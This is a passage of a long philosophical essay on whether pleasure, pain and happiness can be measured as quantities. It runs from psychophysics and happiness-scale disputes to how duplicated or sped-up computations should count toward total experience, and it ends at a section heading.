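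The logarithmic law is also older than Weber's experiments. Daniel Bernoulli derived it from other principles in 1738, according to *Early Alternative Derivations of Fechner's Law* (Masin, Zudini and Antonelli, 2009). He too assumed that satisfactions have sizes. He proposed that the satisfaction from a small gain of money is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, so doubling a fortune adds the same satisfaction whether the owner is rich or poor.

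### The quantity objection

Johannes von Kries, a physiologist at Freiburg, argued in 1882 that to measure anything, we need a way to find out whether two differences are equal. We can lay one rod against another, but we cannot lay the change in feeling between weights of 100 g and 102 g against the change between 1,000 g and 1,020 g. Von Kries concluded that we can only decide to call the two changes equal. William James objected in 1890 that our feeling of pink is not a part of our feeling of scarlet. Psychologists came to call this line of criticism the quantity objection.

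James's objection is close to Bergson's, and the example of temperature counts against it too. Von Kries's objection is harder to answer. Physicists eventually justified calling two differences in temperature equal by connecting temperature with volume, pressure and heat through well-tested laws. If psychologists have no comparable laws for sensations, calling two differences in sensation equal may be only a convention.

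Fechner was still defending his position in 1887. He argued that people can judge differences directly, for example by choosing a grey that looks midway between black and white. Such judgments can at least be checked. Suppose a man chooses a middle grey this way, then a dark grey midway between black and the middle grey, and a light grey midway between the middle grey and white. If he is comparing real distances, he should pick the middle grey again when asked for the midpoint of the dark and light greys, whereas a mere convention would give him no reason to do so.

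S. S. Stevens asked people for numbers instead. In the 1950s he presented lights, sounds and other stimuli, and told people to choose numbers in proportion to how strong each one seemed. The answers fitted a power law,

*S* = *k* *I*ᵃ

with a different exponent *a* for each kind of stimulus. It was about 1/3 for the brightness of a light in the dark, close to 1 for the length of a line, and about 3.5 for an electric shock. Doubling the intensity of a light therefore made it seem about 26% brighter, and doubling the current made a shock seem about eleven times as strong.

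The numbers people give may reflect how they use numbers, so Stevens also had them adjust one stimulus until it seemed as strong as another, such as a light as bright as a sound was loud. The power laws predicted the matches well, but Fechner's law predicts the same kind of match. If loudness is *a* log *I* and brightness is *b* log *J*, setting them equal gives *J* = *I*^(*a*/*b*), which is a power law between the light and the sound. The matches show that people are consistent across the senses, but not which scale is right. The exponents also depend a good deal on the experimenter's technique.

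### A test that needs only order

In 1964 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey described additive conjoint measurement, a way to test, using only judgments of more and less, whether an attribute is quantitative. It works for an attribute that depends on two factors we can vary separately.

Suppose a listener hears one tone in each ear, and each tone can be soft, medium or strong. He ranks the nine combinations from quietest (1) to loudest (9):

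| | Right ear soft | Right ear medium | Right ear strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left ear soft** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Left ear medium** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Left ear strong** | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranking looks sensible, since turning up either tone always makes the combination louder. But suppose each ear contributes an amount of loudness and the two amounts add up. Write *L* for the left ear's contribution and *R* for the right's. The table gives us

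*L*(soft) + *R*(medium) > *L*(medium) + *R*(soft), because 3 is above 2

*L*(medium) + *R*(strong) > *L*(strong) + *R*(medium), because 8 is above 7

If we add these together and cancel what appears on both sides, we get

*L*(soft) + *R*(strong) > *L*(strong) + *R*(soft)

The listener ranked these combinations the other way round, at 4 and 6, so no contributions that add up across the ears could produce his ranking. If ranks 4 and 6 were swapped, contributions of 0, 2 and 4 from the left ear and 0, 3 and 6 from the right would reproduce the whole order.

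This requirement is called double cancellation. Luce and Tukey proved that if the order satisfies it and some other conditions, we can assign numbers to both factors so that their sums match the order. One of the other conditions is that we can always adjust one factor to make up for a change in the other. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius temperatures.

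That condition lets us compare differences, which von Kries thought impossible. Suppose that raising the right tone from level 1 to level 2 and raising it from level 2 to level 3 both have the same effect as raising the left tone from soft to medium. Then the two steps on the right are equal in loudness, and we didn't need a convention to make them so.

Experimenters have tried this test on loudness. Willem Levelt and his colleagues reported in 1972 that the contributions of the two ears added up, but Gerd Gigerenzer and Gerhard Strube reported in 1983 that additivity broke down in some conditions. A failure like this is ambiguous, since loudness might be a quantity even if the ears interfere with each other. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) also explains that a single mistaken answer is enough to break conditions this strict, and that for a long time researchers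 had no good way to allow for error. Newer statistical methods have largely solved this problem.

Michell thinks psychologists have little excuse for ignoring such tests. He complains that they routinely assume that abilities, attitudes and feelings are quantities, helped by Stevens's loose definition of measurement, under which scoring a questionnaire counts as measuring. His criticism is that psychologists have not shown this assumption to be true. Feelings could still be quantities, and an attribute that passed the tests would be evidence against Bergson.

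### Adding up moments of pleasure and pain

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would continuously record how much pleasure a person was feeling. If we plotted the readings against time, the area under the curve would be the person's total happiness over that period, and we could add the totals for different people. His unit was the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure, and he assumed that all such increases were equal. Fechner's law depends on the same assumption.

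Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin showed in 1997 how someone could add up moments without that assumption. They started with what they called instant utility, which is how good or bad an experience is at a given moment. A person only has to rank these moments and identify a neutral point that is neither good nor bad. An observer then judges whole episodes, and the judgments must meet three conditions:

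1. Adding a neutral period to an episode makes it neither better nor worse.
2. Making any moment of an episode better never makes the whole episode worse.
3. If part of an episode is replaced with something better overall, the whole episode improves.

If the judgments meet these conditions, we can assign each level of instant utility a value so that the observer's ranking of episodes matches their total value over time. These values come from trade-offs between level and duration. For example, if one minute of pain at level 7 is as bad as two minutes at level 6, level 7 must count as twice as bad as level 6. This resembles Luce and Tukey's method, with clock time as one of the factors.

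The result shows that moments can have sizes even if people can only rank them. But those sizes come from the observer's judgments about how bad different episodes are. Someone who thinks intense pain matters more than any amount of mild pain will make different trade-offs, or perhaps refuse to make any. So we could have a good scale of badness without discovering how much pain anyone felt.

The third condition is also demanding, because a moment's contribution must not depend on what came before or after it. The same dull ache can be a relief if it follows agony or a disappointment if it follows comfort. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin can reply that each moment's rating should already include any relief or disappointment the person feels then.

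People's judgments of their past experiences do not follow these conditions. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), people held one hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for a further half-minute while the water warmed by one degree, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one. We can see that this is strange without a scale of pain, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

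Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried the same idea in a hospital. They randomly assigned 682 patients to either an ordinary colonoscopy or one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Every minute, patients reported their pain by moving a marker on a screen, and a computer converted its position to a score from 0 to 10. Afterwards, they rated the total discomfort by marking a 10-centimetre line.

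| | Ordinary ending | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain during the procedure | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort as remembered | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Patients who had the gentler ending remembered less discomfort, and 8.3% ranked the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, compared with 14% of the others. They were also slightly more likely to come back for another colonoscopy (53% compared with 48%), but this could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history and the results of the examination.

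Multiplying average pain by duration gives totals of about 99 for the ordinary procedure and 97 for the gentler one, so these patients remembered less pain but had about the same amount in total. Comparing patients within the trial gives better evidence that remembered pain is not a sum of the pain at each moment. Longer procedures were no less painful on average, so they usually involved more pain in total. Yet the correlation between duration and remembered discomfort was only 0.10, compared with 0.56 for average pain and 0.44 for the worst pain.

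The patients therefore gave two conflicting reports of the same experience. The reports they made at the time seem a better guide to how much it hurt, because they did not depend on memory. But multiplying those ratings by minutes treats a pain of 8 as exactly twice as bad as a pain of 4, and nothing in the trial establishes that.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Governments and economists rely on even simpler numbers. The General Social Survey in the United States asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers often code the answers as 2, 1 and 0 and compare averages. Consider two imaginary towns:

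| | Not too happy (0) | Pretty happy (1) | Very happy (2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Town B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.0 |

Town A seems happier, but if the answers only have an order, we could just as well code "very happy" as 4. The averages would then be 1.5 for Town A and 1.6 for Town B, so Town B would seem happier although nobody had changed their answer.

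Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that the problem is deeper than the choice of labels, because people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. Economists often deal with this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Suppose it does, with means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and variances *σ*₁² and *σ*₂². If we stretch the top of the scale by replacing each level of happiness *h* with e^(*ch*), the mean for a group becomes

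exp(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2)

The variance now contributes to the mean, so a large enough *c* puts the more varied group ahead. For example, if one group has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5, and another has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.9, the ranking reverses when *c* is greater than 0.5. If the more varied group was already ahead, stretching the bottom of the scale instead can reverse the ranking, so a reversal is possible unless the variances are exactly equal.

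In an empirical appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage and disability on happiness. One was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans did not become happier as their country became richer. Assuming that happiness follows a bell curve, they found that its average fell slightly as income per person rose, but its spread also shrank. When they stretched the bottom of the scale enough, so that differences among unhappy people counted for more, average happiness was higher in the richer years.

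Bond and Lang also asked whether any of the rankings would hold without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. With three possible answers, we can be certain that Town A is happier than Town B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and more people in A give the highest answer than people in B give the middle one. None of the nine findings met this condition. Bond and Lang then tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and rejected that assumption in every case they could test. They could not run the test on data with only three answers, because such data do not distinguish happier men from men with lower standards for calling themselves happy.

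Ordered answers alone therefore do not establish most conclusions about average happiness. The conclusions may still be true, and some ways of stretching the scale are more believable than others. An extreme stretch might make the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" a thousand times larger than the step below it, and few people would accept that as a description of their feelings.

In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested whether people's ratings of their feelings predicted what they did later. They used surveys that had followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for 20 to 34 years. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the surveys recorded whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital in the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single rating predicted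 these events better than a set of facts about the person's income, education, family and employment. The chance of leaving a home, partner or job fell as satisfaction rose, in most cases almost in a straight line.

Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people seem to have a reliable numerical scale for their feelings, though nobody knows how they use it. Pedersen and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted, because a number can predict things without measuring anything. They imagine a survey asking people how many Beach Boys records they have bought. The answers would predict arthritis and heart disease, since older people have bought more of them, but they would not measure health.

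The comparison is a little unfair, since a question about job satisfaction at least concerns the feeling being measured. But they are right that the straight line shows less than it seems to. Suppose satisfaction has real amounts, and people's ratings and their chances of staying in a job both rise with its square root. The chance of staying would then rise in a perfectly straight line with the ratings, yet the gap between 8 and 9 would represent much more satisfaction than the gap between 2 and 3. The line relates ratings to actions, so we can't use it to learn how ratings depend on feelings unless we already know how actions depend on them.

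Pedersen and colleagues also doubt that ratings of feelings can be mistaken in the way measurements can, since it's hard to see how someone could be wrong about how much their head aches. But a person may know exactly how her headache feels and still rate it carelessly or inconsistently. The colonoscopy patients can also misremember how much pain they had reported.

### How far from equal are the steps?

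*A Happy Probability* (2024) may offer a way past this stalemate. It argues that researchers should ask how close ratings come to expressing amounts, rather than whether they express order or amounts. For comparisons between people, the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* also requires that everyone use the scale in the same way and keep doing so over time.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, put a number on how far a set of labels is from having equal steps. Their measure, *C*, compares the variance of the gaps between labels with the largest variance possible on a scale of that length:

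*C* = √(variance of the gaps / largest possible variance)

*C* is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when the whole scale consists of a single jump. In the two-town example, the labels 0, 1 and 4 have gaps of 1 and 3, so *C* is 0.5. The smallest change that would bring Town B level with Town A makes the upper gap twice the lower one, which gives a *C* of about 0.33.

To find out how people really use such scales, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed about 1,270 people in Britain and estimated *C* in four ways:

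- They told half the participants to treat the steps as equal, and compared their answers with everyone else's, which gave 0.105.
- They asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with their height in centimetres, which gave 0.111.
- They did the same with weight, which gave 0.151.
- They let people use sliders to show how large each step on the satisfaction scale seemed to them, which gave an average of 0.105.

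The four methods gave different results for which steps were larger, but all suggested that the steps were fairly even. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore call values below 0.15 plausible and values above 0.3 unlikely. By that standard, Town B is unlikely to be happier than Town A.

They then re-analysed 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals. About 60% of the results could change direction if any labels that keep the order are allowed, and about 20% could if the labels must be plausible. Some results cannot change direction at all, and a simple test identifies them, as *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* also discusses. If a change such as a pay rise makes people more likely to answer above each cut-off on the scale, no relabelling can make it look harmful.

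Comparisons of size are much less reliable. Economists often use these surveys to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing a job, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that these estimates can vary tenfold under plausible labels. So we can often learn from the surveys that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but not how bad it is compared with having less income.

Other researchers avoid averages. The median, the answer of the person in the middle, keeps its rank under any relabelling, but it is "pretty happy" in both towns, so it cannot distinguish them. Liu and Netzer (2023) use the time people take to answer. People tend to answer faster when their feeling is well inside a category than when it is near a boundary, so response times give some information about differences among people who tick the same box.

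None of this work meets Michell's demand. When people say that the steps on a satisfaction scale seem equal, they may be judging amounts of satisfaction or just reading evenly spaced numbers. Height and weight are known to be quantities, so even accurate ratings of them cannot show that satisfaction is one. Kaiser and Lepinteur assume that differences in satisfaction can be compared, and find that, if they can, people's answers match those differences fairly closely.

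### Valence as a physical quantity

A direct measure of how good or bad an experience feels, known as its valence, would avoid the problems with ratings. Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, claimed in *Principia Qualia* (2016) that valence is a definite property of physical systems that scientists could in principle calculate. He starts with an idea from integrated information theory, that every experience corresponds exactly to some mathematical structure. He hypothesizes that the more symmetrical the structure is, the more pleasant the experience, and that this pleasantness is identical to the symmetry, not just correlated with it.

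If Johnson is right, an experience has an amount of pleasantness whether or not anyone can report it, so valence, at least, is a quantity. But his hypothesis is still a conjecture. He offers predictions he considers falsifiable, but nobody can test the identity directly, because nobody can calculate the mathematical structure for a living brain. Johnson also thinks integrated information theory is flawed and needs revising, so it isn't settled which structure to calculate.

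He also needs a way to measure how much symmetry a structure has. A square has eight symmetries, counting rotations, reflections and leaving it alone, and an oblong has four, but it would be strange to call the square twice as symmetrical. A square with one corner slightly out of place has almost none, though it is still nearly a square. Valence also has a neutral point between pleasure and pain, and a count of symmetries has no obvious equivalent.

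Researchers could look for indirect evidence by checking whether brain activity is more regular or harmonious when people feel good, but they would have to ask people how good they felt. If those answers just rank feelings from worse to better, even a perfect match would show only that more symmetry goes with more pleasure, not that twice the symmetry is twice the pleasure.

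## How much experience does a computation contain?

Even with a perfect scale of pleasantness, we would need to know how many experiences a machine has and how long each one lasts to work out how much pleasure it produces. These questions rarely come up with people, since each of us has one brain and all our brains work at about the same speed. But a program can run on two computers at once, or twice as fast on a better one.

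Suppose minds are computations, and a computer simulates a woman and her surroundings through one pleasant day. The program takes 24 hours to run, and her day is worth 10 units of good experience. Someone who wants more good experience might run the program on two computers, run it at double speed, or split every wire in the computer in two. Whether any of these changes would produce more good experience depends on how we count experience.

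### Two brains in the same state

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. On the view he calls Duplication, there are two, although nobody could tell them apart from the inside. On the rival view, Unification, there is only one, with two physical bases.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, so there is no moral reason not to do it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. He thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case chance will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true as well, nothing we did could cause any pain or pleasure.

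Bruno (2008), replying on a mailing list, called this wishful thinking, which is a fair complaint because a view can have terrible consequences and still be true. He thought ethics would survive because some histories are rare relative to others, even if every experience occurs. But that comparison requires a way to count or weigh histories, which Unification seems to rule out. Duplication does not entirely solve the problem either, because adding a new pain to a universe that already contained infinitely many would not increase the total.

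Bostrom's argument from evidence is stronger. Astronomers measure the temperature of the background radiation in space as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a false reading of 3.1. We trust our own reading because such observers are rare. If Unification were true, each distinct experience would exist only once, so experiences of reading 3.1 would be as common as experiences of reading 2.7, and we could learn nothing from our instruments.

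Unification also has a strange implication. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no brain has been in before, and stop at 10:34 because a brain in a distant galaxy has already gone through the next states. Bostrom found only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who had explicitly defended Unification. Zuboff used it to argue that all conscious life is a single person.

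### Splitting a wire

If two computers running the same program have two experiences, we can ask when the second one begins. Bostrom imagines turning one computer into two, starting with a single copper wire:

1. A current passes along the wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a flat plane running along the length of the wire. No current crosses it.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
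4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves far apart.

Doing this to every wire, gate and memory register would leave us with two computers. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins at step 3, because imagining a plane changes nothing and step 4 only separates parts that already work independently. Before step 3, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half. Afterwards, the two halves would behave differently if they received different inputs.

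No current crossed the plane before step 3 either, so the difference is in what would have happened. Bishop argued that such facts cannot affect experience, so anyone who agrees with him needs another way to count.

If we split only the wires, the halves meet again at every gate. Bostrom thinks there is still only one experience, because no separate stretch of circuit does enough computation to support an experience. Longer separate stretches can duplicate part of an experience. For example, if we insulated the two halves of the whole computer from each other only for the last six hours of the woman's day, her experience of those hours would occur twice. If her pleasure was spread evenly over the day, the total would be 12.5 units.

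The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks about a computer that runs a simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote to protect against errors. By Bostrom's reasoning, the woman has one day of experience if the computer takes the vote after every gate, and three days if it does so only at the end.

### Three ways to add up the day

We could calculate the total in at least three ways. We could count distinct experiences, so that an exact repeat adds nothing. We could count physical runs, so that every independent run adds 10 units. Or we could count clock time, so that each independent run adds value in proportion to how long it takes.

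| | Distinct experiences | Physical runs | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Run on two computers | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Run once at double speed | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Every wire split, halves rejoining at each gate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Every wire and gate split, halves never rejoining | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose that an optimiser has 100 computers for 24 hours, and each can run at double speed. If it counts distinct experiences, it will run 200 different pleasant days, for a total of 2,000 units. The days need not differ much, and a new pattern on the woman's teacup might be enough to distinguish them.

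If it counts physical runs, it has no reason to vary anything. It will find the best day it can and run that day 200 times. Before it starts, it will split every circuit in two, which raises the total from 2,000 units to 4,000 without using more copper. It will keep splitting the circuits for as long as they still work.

If the optimiser counts clock time, it will still split the circuits, but it will not pay for fast processors. Without splitting, 100 computers produce 1,000 units in 24 hours whether their processors are fast or slow. Running the simulated day once over 48 hours is worth as much as running it twice at full speed, so the optimiser might stretch a single pleasant moment for as long as the machine lasts. It would need to know whether the woman feels anything while the computer pauses between steps.

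A person could accept Duplication and still count only distinct experiences when judging value, because they think a second identical day is real but adds nothing of value. That is easier to believe about pleasant days than about painful ones, since few people would say that a second person's agony did not matter just because it was exactly like the first person's.

### Fractions of an experience

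Bostrom also argues that a computer can have less than one whole experience. Suppose an "and" gate gives the right output only 99% of the time because its behaviour is inherently random, rather than because a fault sometimes switches it off. A computer made of these gates will usually go wrong, since it has about one chance in 23,000 of getting 1,000 operations in a row right. With enormous luck, though, it could get through the woman's whole day without an error.

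It is hard to say whether the lucky computer has run the program. A computer with perfectly reliable gates would have run it, while one whose gates gave random outputs that happened to be right would only have imitated it by chance. We can imagine a series of computers between these two, each slightly less reliable than the one before.

Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. The parts of the experience could not disappear one at a time either, since they all depend on equally unreliable gates. He concludes that as reliability falls, the amount of experience falls smoothly while its character stays the same. A computer might produce 0.85 of an experience, and the woman's day would be worth 8.5 units. He gives no formula for calculating a figure like 0.85 from the reliability of the gates.

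The woman would notice nothing, so it is not obvious what there is less of. Bostrom answers that there is less experience in the same sense as when one person rather than two has a certain pain. But in that case we can point to the person who was spared, whereas we can't point to anyone who is missing 0.15 of the woman's day.

Someone could say instead that there is no definite answer to whether the lucky computer ran the program. Bostrom replies that we could then adopt fractions to make a vague concept more precise. But we could do this in many ways. One person might assign the computer 0.85 of an experience and another 0.6, and they would disagree only about which convention to adopt.

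Chalmers's fading qualia argument has a gap if experience can decrease in quantity without changing in quality. Bostrom points out that Joe, the part-silicon patient, might see bright red throughout while the quantity of his experience fell. Joe would then not be mistaken about what he sees, because the colour would never look different to him.

### Does a faster mind have less pleasure?

Many people think the double-speed run is worth the full 10 units, because the simulated woman has her breakfast, her walk and her evening with friends however fast the computer works. If they are right, speed is extremely valuable, because electronic circuits can change state billions of times faster than neurons. Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* applies similar reasoning to animals and concludes that, other things being equal, songbirds and honey bees in pain probably suffer more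 per minute than animals whose experience runs more slowly.

In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen (2023) argues that we have no good reason to measure pain by how long it feels. He sets aside mistaken beliefs about time, since a man who is in pain for six minutes and thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. For felt duration to matter, the experience itself would have to be different, and Mogensen considers two accounts of how.

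Some philosophers think that time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. This would explain why a driver whose steering failed felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen accepts that this explanation may be right, but he doubts that a pain is any worse just because the sufferer is thinking faster. Faster thoughts might make the pain more intense, but that would not be a difference in duration.

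Other philosophers think that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that felt duration depends on the number of frames. People see a light as steady if it flickers more than about 60 times a second, but a pied flycatcher can detect flicker up to about 146 times a second, so the bird may have more frames per second than we do. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and a minute of its pain would contain either no frames, one very long frame or infinitely many. Comparing its pain with ours by counting frames would give absurd results.

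The number of frames might matter if moments of unconsciousness separated them, because more frames would leave less time without pain. Suppose that each frame lasts 10 milliseconds and each gap lasts 20. Adding frames of the same length could make a minute of pain at most three times as bad, because by then the frames would fill every gap. In general, if frames last *x* and gaps last *y*, the limit is 1 + *y*/*x*. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

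Mogensen also discusses a simulation much like the woman's day, run at several speeds. One argument for giving every run the same value is that the person could not tell them apart. But to compare two runs, we have to decide which moments correspond. Six hours after the start, the woman in the ordinary run is a quarter of the way through her day, while the woman in the fast run is halfway through hers. The runs are easy to tell apart if we match moments by the clock, and matching them by their place in the day already assumes that clock time does not matter.

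Mogensen objects to calling two experiences indistinguishable whenever *some* way of matching their moments makes them alike. In Mogensen's example, a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain, for one second in one case and for two seconds in another. The longer pain seems worse, even though the two are exactly alike at every point if we match each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* of the longer one.

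Another argument appeals to computationalism. Turing's idealised computer goes from one state to the next, and its description doesn't specify how long a step takes. The argument is that if a mind is such a computation, the time the computation takes can't affect what the mind feels. Mogensen replies that experience takes place in time, so a model that leaves time out is incomplete, and we can't infer from the omission that time is irrelevant to experience.

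A reader answered that the point does not depend on Turing's model. The reader described two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one in half the time, and thought that any plausible theory would give the two experiences the same value. Mogensen said that his objection applied to any model of the mind that leaves out time. When the reader asked what such a model failed to explain, Mogensen said it was how experience unfolds in time. He agreed that this might not matter ethically.

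Mogensen seems right that we cannot infer how much clock time matters from its absence in Turing's model. But a description can be incomplete without leaving out anything that matters to a person's welfare, and he gives no positive reason to value the two brains differently. He does not claim to have shown that clock time is the right measure, and he thinks it possible that neither clock time nor felt time matters in itself.

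### Is there a fact about how much suffering exists?

We can count runs of a program only if we know which program a machine is running. Johnson, who thinks that valence is a physical property, illustrated this problem to Tomasik in 2017 with a bag of popcorn. When we shake the bag, some contrived labelling of the movements makes them match a simulation of someone being tortured, while other labellings do not. If no labelling is the correct one, then on a computational view there is no fact about whether we have tortured anyone. Johnson concludes that there would be no fact about how much suffering exists anywhere. Someone could prove either of two situations better than the other by choosing the labels.

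Tomasik already accepted that a system's computation depends on how we interpret it, but he did not think this made suffering unimportant. His essay *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness* compares asking whether a digital mind is conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is a table. We may know everything about the rock and still have to decide whether to call it a table.

Tomasik (2014) suggests in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* that every physical process is a computation with some kind of consciousness. According to Open Philanthropy's published notes of a conversation with him, he thinks that a thing's degree of consciousness depends on how well it fits our concept of consciousness, and that everything fits it to some extent.

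To deal with competing interpretations, Tomasik suggests averaging over them. If *V* is the value of the computation that a system performs on a given interpretation, and *w* is the weight we give that interpretation, then

value of the system = sum of *w* × *V* over all interpretations

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose that we give a weight of 0.9 to the interpretation on which the computer simulates the woman's pleasant day, worth 10, and a weight of 0.1 to one on which it simulates a miserable day, worth −20. The total is 9 − 2, or 7 units.

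Tomasik considers giving simpler interpretations more weight by halving an interpretation's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. One that needs 10 more bits than another would get about a thousandth of the weight. This would make the torture in the popcorn almost negligible, but it would also favour very simple computations, which occur everywhere in physics. Tomasik acknowledges that their combined value might outweigh that of all human lives.

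The formula also leaves open how to divide the world into systems. If we treat two computers running the woman's day as separate systems, we get 20 units. If we treat them as one system, we could interpret it as simulating one day or two, so we must again choose between Unification and Duplication.

Johnson objects that people who disagree about suffering would have no way to settle the matter. Tomasik and Yudkowsky have similar views of consciousness, but Tomasik thinks that many animals suffer, while Yudkowsky has been confident that they do not. Tomasik hopes that empathy and better neuroscience will bring people's judgments closer together. Johnson replies that people have no reason to converge unless there is a fact for them to converge on.

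That claim is too strong, because people with similar purposes can agree on where to draw a line without discovering a hidden fact. Biologists mostly agree on what is alive, though they disagree about viruses. But Johnson is right that much more depends on the answer when the question is about suffering. Someone who believes that suffering must be eliminated, and that each of us decides what counts as suffering, could justify almost anything.

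### Tying computations to counterfactuals

A critic of Johnson's suggested a rule that would exclude the popcorn. Under this rule, a physical system contains a computation only if the system would behave differently if the computation had different values. For example, suppose a variable in a program controls the brightness of a screen. If the variable had been 8 instead of 3, the screen would have been brighter, so the computer contains that variable. Nothing comparable is true of the popcorn and the imaginary victim's brain.

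Johnson replied that we could always relabel the popcorn to fit the new value without changing how it moves. This works only if we may choose new labels for each imagined case. Chalmers's reply to Putnam requires fixing the labels in advance, and the popcorn then fails the test. The critic admitted that the rule needs a theory of what would happen if a computation had come out differently, and that nobody has a complete one.

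Even a complete theory might not give us a way to count experiences. We can imagine two computers running the same program. If the program itself gave a different result, both screens would change, which suggests one computation in two places. If we interfered with only one computer, only its screen would change, which suggests two computations. Bostrom uses the second kind of case to count experiences, but the rule does not require us to do so.

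### Counting without computationalism

Johnson's solution is to give up computationalism and tie experience directly to physical structure. This removes the popcorn problem and some related puzzles. In one of these, Aaronson imagines a computer that simulates a brain entirely in encrypted form, while the only key is in another galaxy. Anyone nearby would see the machine turn one random-looking string of digits into another. A computationalist has to decide whether the machine is having that brain's experiences, while Johnson can ignore the encryption and examine the machine's physical structure.

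But Bostrom first raised the question of duplication about brains, not computers. Two brains that match atom for atom could have one experience or two, whatever experience depends on. The problem of duration also remains, since one animal's brain might work faster than another's. Even if Johnson could calculate how pleasant a single structure is, he would still have to decide how to add up many structures over time.

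The problem of splitting also remains, though different physical theories give different answers. Suppose we gradually insulate the two halves of a system that is conscious according to integrated information theory. Under the theory's exclusion rule, the system has one experience while the whole has more integrated information than either half. Once each half has more than the whole, the number of experiences goes from one to two, with none of the fractional values Bostrom proposes in between.

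If qualia are substances, as Jones and LaRock believe, someone might measure experience by the amount of the substance. Dividing a system in two would then leave the total unchanged, so an optimiser would make more of the substance instead of splitting circuits.

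## Must value be a quantity to be optimised?

Counting distinct experiences, physical runs or clock time gives the optimiser a number to increase. Step 5 of the six-step argument assumes that an optimiser pursues only what a numerical objective represents. But an optimiser selects whatever ranks highest, and people can rank things without assigning them amounts. So we need to know which rankings numbers can represent, and whether an optimiser can use the others. These are questions of logic, and their answers don't depend on whether we can measure pleasure.

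### Bentham's sum and Mill's priority

Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), wanted legislators to add up pleasures and pains. For one person, a pleasure's value depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, the legislator also considers whether its pleasures will lead to more pleasures or to pains, and how many people it affects. The legislator adds up the pleasures for each person, subtracts the pains, and combines the results for everyone. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought the closer we came to it, the more exact our judgments would be.

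He gave no formula for combining intensity with duration. If we multiply them, an hour at intensity 100 is worth 100 units, and so are 10,000 hours at intensity 0.01. On this scheme, even the faintest pleasure outweighs any other if it lasts long enough.

Bentham's follower John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), agreed that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends, but thought it absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone. He proposed asking people who know two pleasures well. If they prefer one and "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure" they could enjoy, it is better in quality. He believed that such people always favour a life that uses their intellect, imagination and moral feelings. He wrote that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied.

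Some people who know both kinds of pleasure spend their time on the lower kind. Mill answered that they are giving in to temptation, or have lost the capacity for the higher kind through lack of use. This makes his claim hard to refute, because he can dismiss anyone who calmly prefers the lower pleasure as no longer a competent judge. His better point was that even to find out which of two pains is more intense, we can only ask people who have felt both.

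Mill may have thought that the amount of lower pleasure sometimes matters. He wrote that a difference in quality makes quantity "of small account", and most of his examples compare whole ways of life. On the strict version of his view, any gain in higher pleasure, however small, outweighs any gain in lower pleasure, and this version is harder for an optimiser to handle.

### Turning a ranking into numbers

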